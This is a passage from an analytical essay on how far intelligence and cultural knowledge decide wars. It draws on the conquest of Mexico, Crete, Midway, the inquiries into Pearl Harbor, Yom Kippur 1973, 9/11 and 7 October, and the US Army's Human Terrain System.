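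The Mexica also seem to have read the Spaniards much better than Todorov allows. Moctezuma had the coast watched from 1517, when the first Spanish ship appeared, and sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats. Messengers reported on every stage of the march. By the time the Spaniards arrived, Moctezuma had heard so much about the sermon they gave along the way that he asked them to skip it. Townsend thinks he let them in for good reason, since he knew that they won battles in the open and that heavy losses near his capital would have encouraged his subjects to rebel. His warriors also learned to make longer spears to use against horsemen, and to paddle their canoes in zigzags so that the Spaniards couldn't aim their guns.

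Moctezuma couldn't find out who the Spaniards were or how many more would come. The Spaniards had ships, maps and printed books, and knew of a world that the Mexica had never heard of. So Townsend gives knowledge a role in the victory, but a different one from Todorov's. In her account, the Spaniards' advantage was knowing more about the world, and they needn't have been better at understanding other people.

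The Spaniards could be very bad at understanding their adversary. In the Spectator, Rey recounts that when Cortés left for the coast in 1520, he took his best interpreters with him. His deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, feared an attack and ordered a massacre at a religious festival, which set off the uprising. The Spaniards' worst disaster thus followed from a lack of understanding, which is perhaps the best evidence in the story that understanding mattered. During the siege, Cortés expected the starving city to surrender, as a European city might. Its defenders fought on, and he demolished the capital he had hoped to hand to his king.

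Much of what we know about Cortés's insight comes from Cortés. The historian Inga Clendinnen, in *Defeat*, a chapter of a history of the Aztecs, finds that he systematically exaggerated his control over other men. He also had legal reasons to say that Moctezuma had submitted early. He had left Cuba without permission, and the king could annex only lands that submitted willingly or were won in a just war. Cortés claimed to have arrested Moctezuma a week after arriving and to have ruled through him for months. Townsend thinks the arrest more likely took place in April 1520, when Narváez's landing left Cortés with little to lose.

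The evidence for the Mexica's supposed paralysis is no better. The Florentine Codex is the main source for the omens and for the story that the Mexica took Cortés for the returning god Quetzalcoatl. Young men from the old Mexica elite wrote it for a Spanish friar a generation after the conquest. Townsend suggests they wanted to show that their fathers and grandfathers, who had been priests and nobles, had seen the disaster coming.

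The evidence supports a weaker claim than Todorov's. Cortés needed to know that the Mexica had enemies, and he would probably have died without that knowledge. But he learned this within months, from people who had their own reasons to tell him. After that, he seems to have lacked men, horses and powder more than insight, except in the spring of 1520.

### The Montejos in Yucatán

Francisco de Montejo, who had sailed with Cortés in 1519, set out to conquer Yucatán in 1527 with advantages Cortés had lacked. Spaniards had known the coast for ten years, Aguilar had lived among its people, and Montejo knew how Cortés had beaten the Mexica. Montejo and his son of the same name looked hard for local rivalries to exploit or create.

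The Maya of Yucatán had plenty of rivalries, but they lived in more than a dozen small provinces, and no single power ruled them all. There was therefore no hated overlord to unite against and no capital whose fall would end the war. The Montejos made alliances, notably with the Pech and Xiu dynasties, but these were often unreliable, and each brought in only a small territory. By 1535 the Spaniards had left the peninsula. The younger Montejo returned in 1540 and founded Mérida in 1542. A large revolt followed in 1546, and the last independent Maya kingdom, to the south, held out until 1697.

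The Montejos understood the value of local divisions at least as well as Cortés had in 1519, but their enemy wasn't organized in a way that made this knowledge useful. The comparison is imperfect because Yucatán also had no gold, and news of the treasure in Peru drew away many of Montejo's men. Still, it suggests that the success credited to Cortés's insight was partly due to Mexico's political structure. An empire with resentful subjects and a powerful neighbour is easier to bring down with allies than a patchwork of small states.

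### Crete, May 1941

We have to guess what each side knew in Mexico from accounts written later by people who had reasons to distort the truth. The codebreaking of the Second World War left much better evidence because the decoded messages are dated.

In April 1941 Germany overran mainland Greece, and Hitler ordered an airborne invasion of Crete. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading the German air force's Enigma cipher. Major-General Bernard Freyberg took command of the island on 30 April, and on 13 May London sent him a summary of the German plan. Paratroopers would seize the airfields at Maleme, Rethymno and Heraklion, and more troops would follow by transport aircraft and by sea. The summary gave the date as 17 May, which later messages corrected to 20 May.

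German intelligence, by contrast, was dreadful. It estimated the garrison at about 5,000 men and expected the Cretans to be friendly. Freyberg had around 40,000 soldiers, including some 10,000 Greeks, and many civilians also fought the Germans.

The Germans came on the morning of 20 May, as predicted, and the defenders were waiting. One German battalion of about 600 men lost some 400 near Maleme on the first day. By nightfall the attackers held no airfields.

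The defenders then lost the battle at Maleme overnight. A New Zealand battalion held the hill overlooking the airfield. Its commander had too few working radios to reach his forward companies and believed the Germans had overrun them. The help he had asked for didn't come in time, and a small counter-attack with two tanks failed, so he withdrew in the dark. On the 21st the Germans took the hill and began landing transport aircraft under shellfire. Freyberg's counter-attack began late the following night, partly because he was holding troops back to meet an invasion by sea. By then the Royal Navy had broken up the convoy. The attack failed, and the evacuation was over by 1 June.

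Freyberg had the relevant intelligence, but he lacked much of what he needed to use it. His men had escaped from Greece without most of their heavy weapons and radios, and the last British fighters had left the island the day before the attack. Accounts differ on how far he failed to act on what he knew. Some historians think he misread the messages and exaggerated the threat from the sea. His son argued that Freyberg had wanted to strengthen Maleme, but that the rules protecting the codebreaking secret stopped him, because doing so could have shown the Germans that their messages were being read.

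The foreknowledge had some value. The Germans lost about 6,000 men on Crete, and Hitler never attempted another airborne invasion on that scale. But the defenders still lost, even though they knew the German plan and outnumbered the attackers, and the Germans had underestimated the garrison by a factor of eight. Crete is a clear counterexample to the idea that the better-informed side wins.

### Midway, June 1942

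A year later, and six months after Pearl Harbor, Admiral Yamamoto planned to attack Midway, a small American island base northwest of Hawaii. He expected the attack to draw out the American aircraft carriers, which his larger fleet could then destroy.

American codebreakers were reading part of the Japanese naval code. It helped them that some Japanese stations had outdated codebooks, so the same message sometimes went out in both the old code and the new one. By early May the codebreakers knew which ships were assembling and when they would sail, but not where they were going, because the Japanese messages referred to the target only as "AF". Some American officers expected an attack on Hawaii or the West Coast.

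The codebreakers suspected that AF was Midway and found a way to check. They used an undersea cable, which the Japanese couldn't intercept, to tell the base to announce by radio in plain English that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards they decoded a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. Elder cites one historian's remark that a Japanese radio operator might have wondered why Midway was broadcasting this uncoded. Japan could then have set its own trap.

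Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, now knew the target, the rough date and the Japanese order of battle. He placed his three available carriers north of Midway to wait. Japan's attacking force had four carriers, but with the aircraft based on Midway, the two sides were nearly even.

On 4 June the ambush almost failed. According to the historian Gerard DeGroot's review *007 is cool, but overrated* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2003), the Japanese destroyed the first five squadrons the American carriers launched. The sixth, a group of dive-bombers, got lost and then came upon the Japanese fleet by accident at a very good moment. Within about five minutes, three of the four Japanese carriers were burning. Aircraft from the fourth, the *Hiryu*, crippled the American carrier *Yorktown* before American aircraft sank the *Hiryu*.

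DeGroot concludes that good intelligence produced the Battle of Midway but had nothing to do with its outcome. This goes too far, since the American dive-bombers could stumble on the Japanese fleet only because Nimitz had used that intelligence to put their carriers within range. Elder argues that intelligence gave the Americans their opportunity, and that chance plays a part in every battle. These claims are compatible. If, hypothetically, foreknowledge raised the American chance of winning from one in ten to one in two, it made victory five times as likely, but the Americans could still easily have lost.

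Midway was also more than a tactical success, since Japan lost four of its six large carriers and never regained the initiative in the Pacific. But Elder's own figures show that the United States had five carriers left after the battle and thirteen more under construction. If Nimitz had lost all three of his carriers at Midway, the war would probably have lasted longer but ended the same way.

### Does force decide?

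Keegan included both battles in *Intelligence in War*, and titled the chapter on Crete "Foreknowledge No Help". He accepts that victory usually requires intelligence, but insists that "ultimately, it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts". In his view, enemies who want to fight will find each other sooner or later, and by then other things matter more than intelligence. He thinks commanders overrate intelligence because a war of attrition is so terrible that they seize on anything that seems to offer a way around it.

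Warner complains in a review that Keegan argues against almost nobody. Keegan says conventional wisdom treats intelligence as the key to success, but cites no one for this, and Warner could think of no working historian of intelligence who would disagree with Keegan's main thesis. Warner also objects that Keegan uses "operational intelligence" for both what a commander needs in a single battle and what a theatre commander needs to run a campaign.

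The Hoover Institution's review cites both Stonewall Jackson's campaign and the German cruisers that raided the southern oceans in the First World War as evidence against Keegan. The Royal Navy cornered the cruisers when British intelligence was good and failed to catch them when it was bad. The reviewer also thinks Keegan's method settles the answer in advance, because no single factor will ever look decisive if we break a battle down into dozens of small events that could each have gone differently.

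This second objection seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it cuts both ways.

If a victory needed the codebreakers, the carriers and the lost squadron, removing any one of them would have changed the result, so it makes little sense to ask which one won the battle. It is more useful to ask which was hardest to come by.

The Hoover reviewer suggests that the answer has changed over time. Fifty years before the review, a tank had at best a 20% chance of destroying another tank with a single shot, and by the early 2000s the figure was about 90%. When weapons seldom miss, success depends more on finding the target, so Keegan's cases, which mostly end in 1945, may understate the value of targeting knowledge today. The argument doesn't extend to knowledge of intentions or sociocultural knowledge, since more accurate weapons don't make an enemy's politics more important.

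Elder's reply to Keegan rests on three battles besides Bull Run and Midway. One is Tannenberg, in August 1914, where one German army faced two Russian armies, each about its own size. The Russians often sent radio messages without encoding them. The Germans learned from one message that the First Army needed at least three more days to join the Second, and from another the Second Army's positions and planned route. They could therefore turn nearly their whole force on the Second Army and surround it. They took some 95,000 prisoners and suffered fewer than 20,000 casualties. Under Lanchester's square law, knowledge is worth most when it lets a force concentrate against one part of the enemy in this way.

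In September 1950, a US Navy lieutenant, Eugene Clark, spent about two weeks among the harbour islands at Inchon, Korea, with a team of local fishermen and partisans. They found that the mud flats the planners had chosen for the landing would not bear the weight of armed marines. The planners changed the landing, which succeeded, and within two weeks UN forces had retaken Seoul. Good knowledge of the tides and mud had helped to save South Korea. The United States then tried to unite Korea by force, but it misjudged whether China would intervene. That mistake helped to defeat the larger aim, and the war ended roughly where it had begun.

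Elder's most lopsided case is the Israeli air strike of 5 June 1967. Israel had 200 aircraft for all its fronts, and Egypt alone had more than twice as many. Over two years, Israeli agents, some working as cooks, had learned where each Egyptian aircraft was, when the radar crews changed shifts and when senior officers would be away. The Israelis attacked when Egyptian pilots would be slowest to reach their aircraft, and destroyed about three-quarters of the Egyptian air force within hours. Elder acknowledges that Egypt's intelligence was terrible, which makes it harder to say how much Israel's excellent intelligence contributed.

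Elder concedes that intelligence alone won none of these battles, and Keegan concedes that fighting without intelligence is striking in the dark. They disagree more about what caused the victories than about what happened.

### What case studies can show

Case studies can show how knowledge leads to a result. At Midway, we can follow the steps from a false report about a water plant to a decoded message, and then to three carriers waiting in the right place. At Maleme, we can see where this process failed. A single case can also refute a universal claim, as Crete refutes the claim that the better-informed side always wins.

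These cases can't show how often knowledge brings victory. Suppose a smaller force meets a larger one in 1,000 battles and has excellent intelligence in 100 of them. If intelligence makes a big difference, the smaller force might win 30 of those 100 battles and 90 of the other 900. If intelligence makes no difference, it might win 10 of the 100 and the same 90 of the 900. A historian looking for five victories by well-informed underdogs could find them either way. To tell the two possibilities apart, someone would have to count the defeats of well-informed underdogs, which would number 70 in the first and 90 in the second, but Elder's five cases include no defeats.

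Cortés, too, is famous because he succeeded. Two earlier expeditions from Cuba had failed, his own later expeditions to Honduras and California went badly, and Narváez died on an expedition to Florida from which only a handful of men returned. Few people write books about how well the captains of these expeditions understood their opponents. Townsend points out that Europeans repeatedly defeated much larger forces in the Americas and later in Africa, which makes a shared cause, such as technology, a better explanation than one captain's insight. This comparison is sounder than arguing from a single case, but it still leaves out most of the failures.

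Close results make the problem worse, because small events could have reversed them without changing what the codebreakers knew. If the New Zealanders on Crete had stayed on their hill until morning, and the lost squadron at Midway had turned back to save fuel, Crete would now be the standard example of a victory through codebreaking, and Midway the standard example of foreknowledge that didn't help.

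## Surprise attacks that the data foretold: findings of the official inquiries

After a disastrous surprise attack, governments usually appoint investigators to find out who knew what, and when. Because they can demand documents and question witnesses, investigators can often establish what people believed before the attack much better than historians can for older wars. We can learn from these inquiries how warnings get lost, but not how often, because nobody holds an inquiry into an attack that never came.

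Four of the most closely studied cases are Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001, and Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Each victim had collected a lot of information that pointed to the attack.

### Pearl Harbor: signals and noise

By the autumn of 1940, American codebreakers could read Japan's most secret diplomatic cipher. In October 1941 they decoded a message asking the Japanese consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. On 27 November Washington sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning". On the morning of 7 December, another decoded message told Japan's diplomats in Washington to deliver their government's final reply at 1 p.m., which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. The bombing began within half an hour of that time and killed about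 2,400 Americans.

In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) divided the evidence into signals, which pointed to what Japan was about to do, and noise, which pointed elsewhere or nowhere. The signals were easy to pick out after the attack, but beforehand they were mixed in with evidence that Japan would attack Siberia, the Philippines or the Panama Canal. Tokyo was also asking about ships in ports other than Pearl Harbor.

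The signals were also scattered. To protect the codebreaking, officials in Washington showed the decoded messages to very few people, and the commanders in Hawaii never saw the one about the five areas. The war warning mentioned only targets in Southeast Asia. General Walter Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, thought the main danger was sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. Washington's last warning, about the 1 p.m. deadline, went by commercial telegraph and arrived after the attack. A radar crew spotted the Japanese aircraft nearly an hour before they arrived, but the officer they told assumed they were American bombers due from California. A congressional committee concluded in 1946 that the commanders in Hawaii had made errors of judgement but had not neglected their duty.

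A made-up example shows how much scattering evidence across agencies can matter. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance of an attack in any given week, and that a warning sign appears in 90% of the weeks before an attack and in 10% of other weeks. Someone who sees the sign should put the chance of an attack at about 2%. Someone who sees three independent signs of this kind should put it at 59%. If three agencies hold one sign each and don't share them, each will correctly conclude from its own sign that an attack is unlikely.

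History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* mentions two problems besides scattering. Earlier false alarms had made America less alert, and American planners had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations", meaning a habit of worrying about familiar dangers instead of likely ones.

A warning might not have saved the fleet. Admiral Nimitz later said that the American battleships would have gone out to meet the Japanese and been sunk in deep water, where nobody could have salvaged them. Japan knew its targets very well, partly from a spy in Honolulu, and its attack was a great tactical success. It then lost the war because it had badly misjudged how the United States would respond.

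### 1973: the "conception"

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in Sinai and on the Golan Heights. Israel had watched both armies gather. The Agranat Commission, the state inquiry that followed, concluded that Israeli military intelligence (Aman) had ample warning and ignored it until the morning of the attack.

According to Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024), the commission traced the failure to a belief that Israelis call the *conceptzia*, or conception. Aman believed that Egypt would not try to retake Sinai until it had enough air power to support a ground offensive, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Since Egypt lacked that air power, Aman concluded there would be no war for several years.

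The conception was originally based on good intelligence. A very well-placed Egyptian source had given Israel documents showing that Egypt's leaders would not fight without better aircraft and missiles. That was true until late 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided to fight without them. From then on, Aman was relying on an outdated model of its opponent.

Some people in Aman read the evidence correctly. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) mentions a junior officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, who wrote two reports in the days before the war arguing that Egypt's exercises along the Suez Canal were a cover for preparing an all-out assault. His superiors didn't pass the reports on.

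Almost any evidence could be made to fit the conception. In the made-up example, a sign counts only because it is more common before an attack than at other times. Egypt often held exercises, and a big exercise also involves moving troops, ammunition and bridging equipment up to the canal. Once Aman had decided it was watching an exercise, none of these movements counted as evidence of war, and seeing more of them couldn't change its mind. Egypt had planned the exercise partly to have this effect.

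A false alarm in the spring of 1973 had made this worse. Egypt appeared to be preparing for war, and Israel partly mobilised, at considerable expense, although the head of Aman thought war unlikely. No attack came, so his judgement carried more weight in October. Nobody in Israel could tell whether the mobilisation had deterred an attack or none had been coming.

On the night of 5 October, the same Egyptian source told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Israel started to mobilise in the morning and expected an attack around sunset, but it came at about 2 p.m.

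Aman had also misunderstood what Sadat wanted. It reasoned that Egypt couldn't win and therefore wouldn't attack. According to Hanauer and Connell, Sadat was trying to force Israel to negotiate the return of Sinai, which didn't require defeating its army. Israeli troops had crossed the canal into Egypt by the time the fighting stopped, but Egypt got all of Sinai back under the 1979 peace treaty. Egypt achieved its strategic goal without a military victory, and knowing where its tanks were would not have helped anyone foresee that.

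### 11 September 2001: knowledge split between agencies

The 9/11 Commission Report (2004) found that the CIA had followed two al-Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had an American visa, and by March it had learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on a watchlist until late August 2001. The FBI then began looking for them but had not found them by 11 September, when both helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

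The FBI had other clues. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix suggested in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a flight school had aroused suspicion. The Minneapolis agents hadn't received the Phoenix memo and didn't know about the two men on the CIA's list. Legal rules, and the agencies' belief that those rules forbade more than they did, discouraged intelligence officers from sharing information with criminal investigators.

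Better sharing might have uncovered part of the plot, but the government's leaders had already received a more general warning. President Bush's daily briefing of 6 August carried the headline "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers again discussed a possible al-Qaeda attack inside the country before 11 September. They had received many threat reports by then, mostly about targets abroad, and the number of reports probably made each one less alarming.

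The 9/11 Commission considered the most important failure to be one of imagination. It cited Wohlstetter's book to draw parallels with 1941, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. The parallel fits the details of the plot, which nobody had put together, better than it fits the general danger, which the CIA had understood and described to the president.

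### 7 October 2023: the plan in the files

At 6:29 a.m. on 7 October 2023, a Saturday and a Jewish holiday, Hamas began firing thousands of rockets from Gaza. According to Israeli army figures in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*, about 5,500 attackers entered Israel, most through 114 breaches in the border fence. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

Israel had obtained Hamas's plan long before the attack. According to ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, Israeli intelligence found a conceptual version in 2018 and a much more detailed one in May 2022. The detailed version, a 40-page document code-named Jericho Wall, called for drones to knock out cameras and communications equipment before fighters attacked army bases and kibbutzim. It said the attack would come on a sabbath or holiday but did not give a date. Hanauer and Connell write that the attack unfolded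 almost exactly as the document had described.

The plan circulated widely in military intelligence. In July 2022 the intelligence officer of the army's Gaza Division briefed senior officers on it and called such an invasion the gravest threat facing Israel's defenders. But some officers who read the new version never learned that its core was four years old. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, heard of the plan only after the attack. Jones and Pinfold had seen no evidence that politicians knew about it, but ynetnews reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu learned of the earlier version in 2018.

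Most senior officers who discussed Jericho Wall thought it described a force that Hamas hoped to build someday. Southern Command's worst case was an attack by several dozen men at six to eight points. A Southern Command summary from November 2022 covered a large above-ground assault in just one of its about 60 pages, under the heading of a "raid".

More warnings came in 2023. In July a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reported that several battalions of Hamas's elite force were practising twice a week to seize kibbutzim. She wrote that this was "a plan designed to start a war". A senior officer replied that the scenario was imaginary. Soldiers watching the border on screens, most of them young women, saw men study the fence with maps, at first once or twice a week and later every day. Superiors told one soldier that the men were farmers, and threatened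 another with a court-martial if she kept talking "nonsense". A source in Gaza told Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to expect an attack in the week after Yom Kippur. Shin Bet's managers assumed that other sources would confirm the warning if it were true, and didn't report it to their superiors.

A few hours before the attack, dozens of Hamas members put Israeli SIM cards into their phones. Shin Bet found that its agents dismissed this because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before (Michigan Public, 2025). At 4:30 a.m. the head of Shin Bet briefed his deputies on the worrying signs, and a team went south, but it was far too small.

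These decisions reflected a new conception among Israeli leaders, who believed that Hamas couldn't mount a large attack and wouldn't want to, because it valued the wages Gazans earned in Israel and the money coming in from the Gulf. Jones and Pinfold argue that this belief came partly from Netanyahu's strategy of containing Hamas and leaving it in charge of Gaza, which intelligence assessments supported. The belief also led Israel to watch Gaza less closely. Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies and no longer covered Gaza at night or at weekends. By one count that Jones and Pinfold cite, the army had 32 battalions in the West Bank and two around Gaza on the eve of the attack.

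Hamas encouraged the belief. Jones and Pinfold think its members, knowing Israel was listening, probably said on the phone what the listeners expected to hear. Protests along the fence gave cover for planting explosives.

Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who drew up the operational plan, opposed carrying it out because he thought Israel's response would devastate Gaza and destroy Hamas. His superiors removed him from his post and went ahead. Like Japan in 1941, Hamas knew its target in great detail, but its leaders either misjudged the response or accepted it.

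### The army's findings, and the missing state inquiry

The army's own investigations, published in February 2025, describe a "complete failure" (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*). The army judged the surprise and the collapse of its defences to be worse than in 1973 (Zitun, *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*). According to DW, it also found that Hamas had begun discussing a large-scale attack after the 2014 war in Gaza and had considered carrying out its plan as early as May 2021. Investigators blamed both the assumption that Hamas did not want a large war and an intelligence system that had gradually lost its familiarity with how the enemy saw the world. The Center for Israel Education (2025) points out that three of the six main findings repeat those of the Agranat Commission: Israel underestimated the enemy, missed warning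 signs and was not ready to fight.

The army could investigate only itself. An outside panel led by the retired general Roni Numa has been examining how the army handled Jericho Wall, but according to ynetnews it can't investigate politicians either. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that in July 2026, while the panel was still working, Numa criticised the army for relying on technology instead of a professional command of language and culture.

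Israel still has no state commission on the attack. In November 2025 the government resolved to set up a commission of its own design, but it later told the High Court that it hadn't had time to pass the necessary law (Bandel, 2026, *Government tells High Court it 'didn't have time'*). In September 2026 the court postponed its ruling on a state commission until after the election and gave the government until 15 January 2027 to state its plans, according to the news site IsraelInfo. Critics fear that evidence will disappear and witnesses' memories will fade in the meantime (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*). The account of the failures may therefore still change, especially on what politicians knew.

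### Unused knowledge, or data without understanding?

These failures can be read as cases where the victims knew what was coming and didn't use the knowledge, or where they had data but never understood it. The first reading counts against premise 3, that an attacker who knows more is likelier to win, because more knowledge would not have helped the victims. On the second reading, understanding may have been what they lacked, and premise 3 could still be true. But this reading can easily turn into the circular defence, so we have to judge what the victims understood by what people wrote down before the attack.

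Pearl Harbor was mostly a failure to understand the available data, since nobody seems to have recorded a firm judgement in the last days before the attack that Japan was about to bomb Hawaii. Before the 11 September attacks, the government barely used the CIA's warning about bin Laden, and nobody worked out the plot itself from the clues.

The two Israeli cases are harder to judge because the answer depends on whose knowledge counts. Siman-Tov in 1973 and the Unit 8200 officer in 2023 wrote down the correct interpretation before the attacks, so it was possible to understand the evidence. Hanauer and Connell therefore emphasise unused knowledge, and write that Israel's leaders were unwilling to see connections that analysts had already made. But the leaders' own recorded judgements were wrong. ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports that military intelligence's internal investigation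 found no adequate military research on Hamas. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026), a former head of Aman's Palestinian department, blames groupthink, contempt for the enemy and more confidence in technology than in cultural understanding.

Both readings seem right for 2023, because a few junior people in the army understood Hamas's intentions but the army as a whole did not. We remember those people because they were right, so their case alone can't show that their superiors were foolish to ignore their warnings. To judge that, we would need to know how many equally urgent warnings had come to nothing, and no inquiry has published a count.

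7 October is an unusually clean case. Of the four conditions for turning knowledge into success, only the second clearly failed, in that decision-makers didn't act. Jericho Wall covered nearly every important question except the date, Israel had more than enough soldiers to defend the border, and Hamas kept to essentially the same plan for 17 months after Israel obtained it. Hanauer and Connell think that if decision-makers had acted, Israel would probably have prevented or contained the attack.

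### Can reform prevent the next one?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts argued that reform can't reliably prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, people's judgements about it are ambivalent, and reforms atrophy once the disaster that inspired them has faded from memory. He attributed most major failures to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and fewer to analysts overlooking relevant data.

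Betts also thinks that the usual remedies either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. One remedy is always to prepare for the worst case. If being caught by surprise does 50 times as much harm as going on alert, then it is worth going on alert whenever the chance of an attack is above 2%. But at a 2% chance, 49 of every 50 alerts will be false alarms, and after a dozen of them people will stop paying attention. Better analysts could move some cases further from this threshold, but they couldn't get rid of the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats Pearl Harbor as a decision of this kind, in which an analyst must either raise the alarm now or wait for more evidence.

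Another remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the accepted view. Israel created a unit for this after 1973. In September 2023, Southern Command set up "red teams" to question the belief that Hamas was deterred. At the end of the month, the teams reported that the belief was largely correct, with further conclusions due in November.

There is also good evidence for atrophy. The Agranat Commission wanted agencies other than Aman to make their own assessments, so that one mistaken view couldn't dominate. Fifty years later, according to Hanauer and Connell, the Mossad and Shin Bet offered little analysis of threats from Gaza. In the United States, Congress created the office of the Director of National Intelligence in response to 11 September, and in 2011 that office abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning.

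A natural reply to Betts is that reforms can work without working every time, and that people rarely count the attacks they prevent. In August 2006 British police arrested a group that was planning to blow up airliners over the Atlantic, after months of surveillance and close cooperation with American and Pakistani agencies. Few people now cite this as a success of intelligence reform. When a state calls off an attack because its target has mobilised, the mobilisation can look like a response to a false alarm. The accurate American and British warnings about Ukraine in 2022 were also successes.

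This reply is compatible with most of what Betts says. If reform cut the chance of missing an attack from 50% to 20%, a country facing ten independent attempts could expect two surprises instead of five. It would still have an 89% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the inquiry afterwards would examine only the failure. Betts has a strong case that surprise will never disappear, but the four attacks give much less support to his view that reform makes little difference, because they leave out the attacks that were foreseen.

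### Could one reader of everything have done better?

An AI system could in principle read everything that a country's agencies collect. It would have helped most where there was too much material for people to read or where related pieces were kept apart. Before 11 September, it would have had both the CIA's file on Mihdhar and Hazmi and the FBI's reports on flight schools. In 1941, it could have read the message about Pearl Harbor together with the one about the 1 p.m. deadline. In the made-up example, putting the pieces together is the difference between 2% and 59%.

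It is less clear that a perfect memory would help with false alarms. A reader who had one could track exactly which signs had preceded real attacks, and would not grow tired of warnings. But Shin Bet's agents dismissed the SIM cards precisely because they remembered that the same thing had happened a year earlier. Ynetnews reports that Hamas had also come close to attacking in the spring of both 2022 and 2023, and that Israel didn't notice at the time, so a reader relying on Israel's files would have counted both seasons as quiet.

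Reading more helps even less against a mistaken belief. Suppose someone is so sure the enemy is deterred that they put the chance of an attack at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 500. After the same three signs, they should still put it below 0.1%. Enough independent evidence would change their mind, but only if they don't explain each sign away as an exercise. Aman had taken the conception for granted in much of what it wrote about Hamas, so a reader who learned about Hamas from those files might well have adopted it. The junior officers who got it right had presumably read much less than their superiors.

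Deception could make a well-informed analyst more confident and less accurate. If Hamas staged its phone calls, an analyst who had listened to 10,000 of them would have heard more false evidence than one who had listened to ten. A careful analyst might notice that the calls didn't fit the training exercises, as the officer in Unit 8200 noticed that the exercises didn't fit the official view. But Hamas seems to have told very few people the date, so even a careful analyst may have had no intelligence that revealed it.

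Someone who sees the danger must also persuade others to act, and the warnings of 2023 failed at this step. An AI system that made the decisions itself could skip the step, but then nobody would be there to overrule its mistaken assumptions.

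## The Human Terrain System and other cultural programmes in Iraq and Afghanistan

In 2007 the US Army began a programme called the Human Terrain System, which attached small teams with civilian social scientists to combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan to study the local people. The inquiries into surprise attacks dealt mostly with knowledge that a state already had, but in this case the Army decided that it lacked sociocultural knowledge and paid for more. It then lost one of the two wars and got much less than it wanted from the other, so we can ask what the extra knowledge did.

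### Why the Army wanted social scientists

By 2004 roadside bombs were killing many American soldiers in Iraq, and new equipment did little to stop them. A Pentagon science adviser, Hriar Cabayan, wanted to know who was planting the bombs and why. He recruited an anthropologist, Montgomery McFate, and they helped develop a database about local society that soldiers could carry on a laptop. According to Sims, in *The Human Terrain System*, a 2015 book for the US Army War College, the Pentagon tried the database in Diyala province and it failed. The Iraqi researchers didn't report their findings accurately, and the brigade's staff had no time to use another database. Colonel Steve Fondacaro, who led the task force against roadside bombs in Iraq, recommended sending experts instead.

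Kipp, Grau and colleagues (2006), at the Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, made the case for the Human Terrain System. They blamed many of the Army's difficulties in Iraq and Afghanistan on its early failure to understand the countries' cultures, and thought its local successes had come where units tried to understand them. Units mostly took what they had learned home at the end of their tours, so their replacements had to start again. Their model was CORDS, a Vietnam War programme that combined intelligence, security and economic development down to hamlet level. They believed that enemy activity had fallen sharply wherever the Americans ran CORDS properly, though they admitted that historians still argue about its success.

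The idea suited an army that was rethinking counterinsurgency, a government's or occupier's campaign against an armed movement that lives among the population. General David Petraeus, who led much of this rethinking, told Newsweek (2013) that an army fighting such a campaign can't succeed without understanding the "human terrain". Even if understanding is necessary, it may not make success likely, because a brigade could understand its district very well and still lose it.

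In June 2006 the Pentagon's organisation for defeating roadside bombs approved $20.4 million for a two-year trial with five teams, three in Iraq and two in Afghanistan. Fondacaro, who now managed the programme, wanted the full two years to work out how to recruit and train the teams, which nobody had done before, but he didn't get that long. The first team, AF1, joined a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division in Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, on 7 February 2007. While it was still there, US Central Command asked for five teams in Baghdad by August, and then for one with every brigade and division in both countries, 26 in all.

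### What a team did

Kipp and his colleagues planned to give each brigade of about 3,000 soldiers a team of five. An officer would lead the team and advise the brigade commander. A cultural analyst, who had to be an anthropologist or sociologist, would do field research in the local language, and a regional specialist would have similar skills. The other two members would have backgrounds in military intelligence, and would question returning patrols and combine the team's research with the brigade's other intelligence work.

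The team was to give the commander three things:

1. An up-to-date database of the area, with maps of such things as clans, local leaders and farming.
2. Studies of particular questions that the commander asked.
3. A link to researchers in Kansas, who could consult experts in government and universities.

When the brigade went home, the team was supposed to stay and work for its replacement.

In practice, teams had between five and nine members, and many split up to work with smaller units. Price (2017), in *Human Terrain at the Crossroads*, judges the database software a failure because it was cumbersome and didn't connect to the military's main systems.

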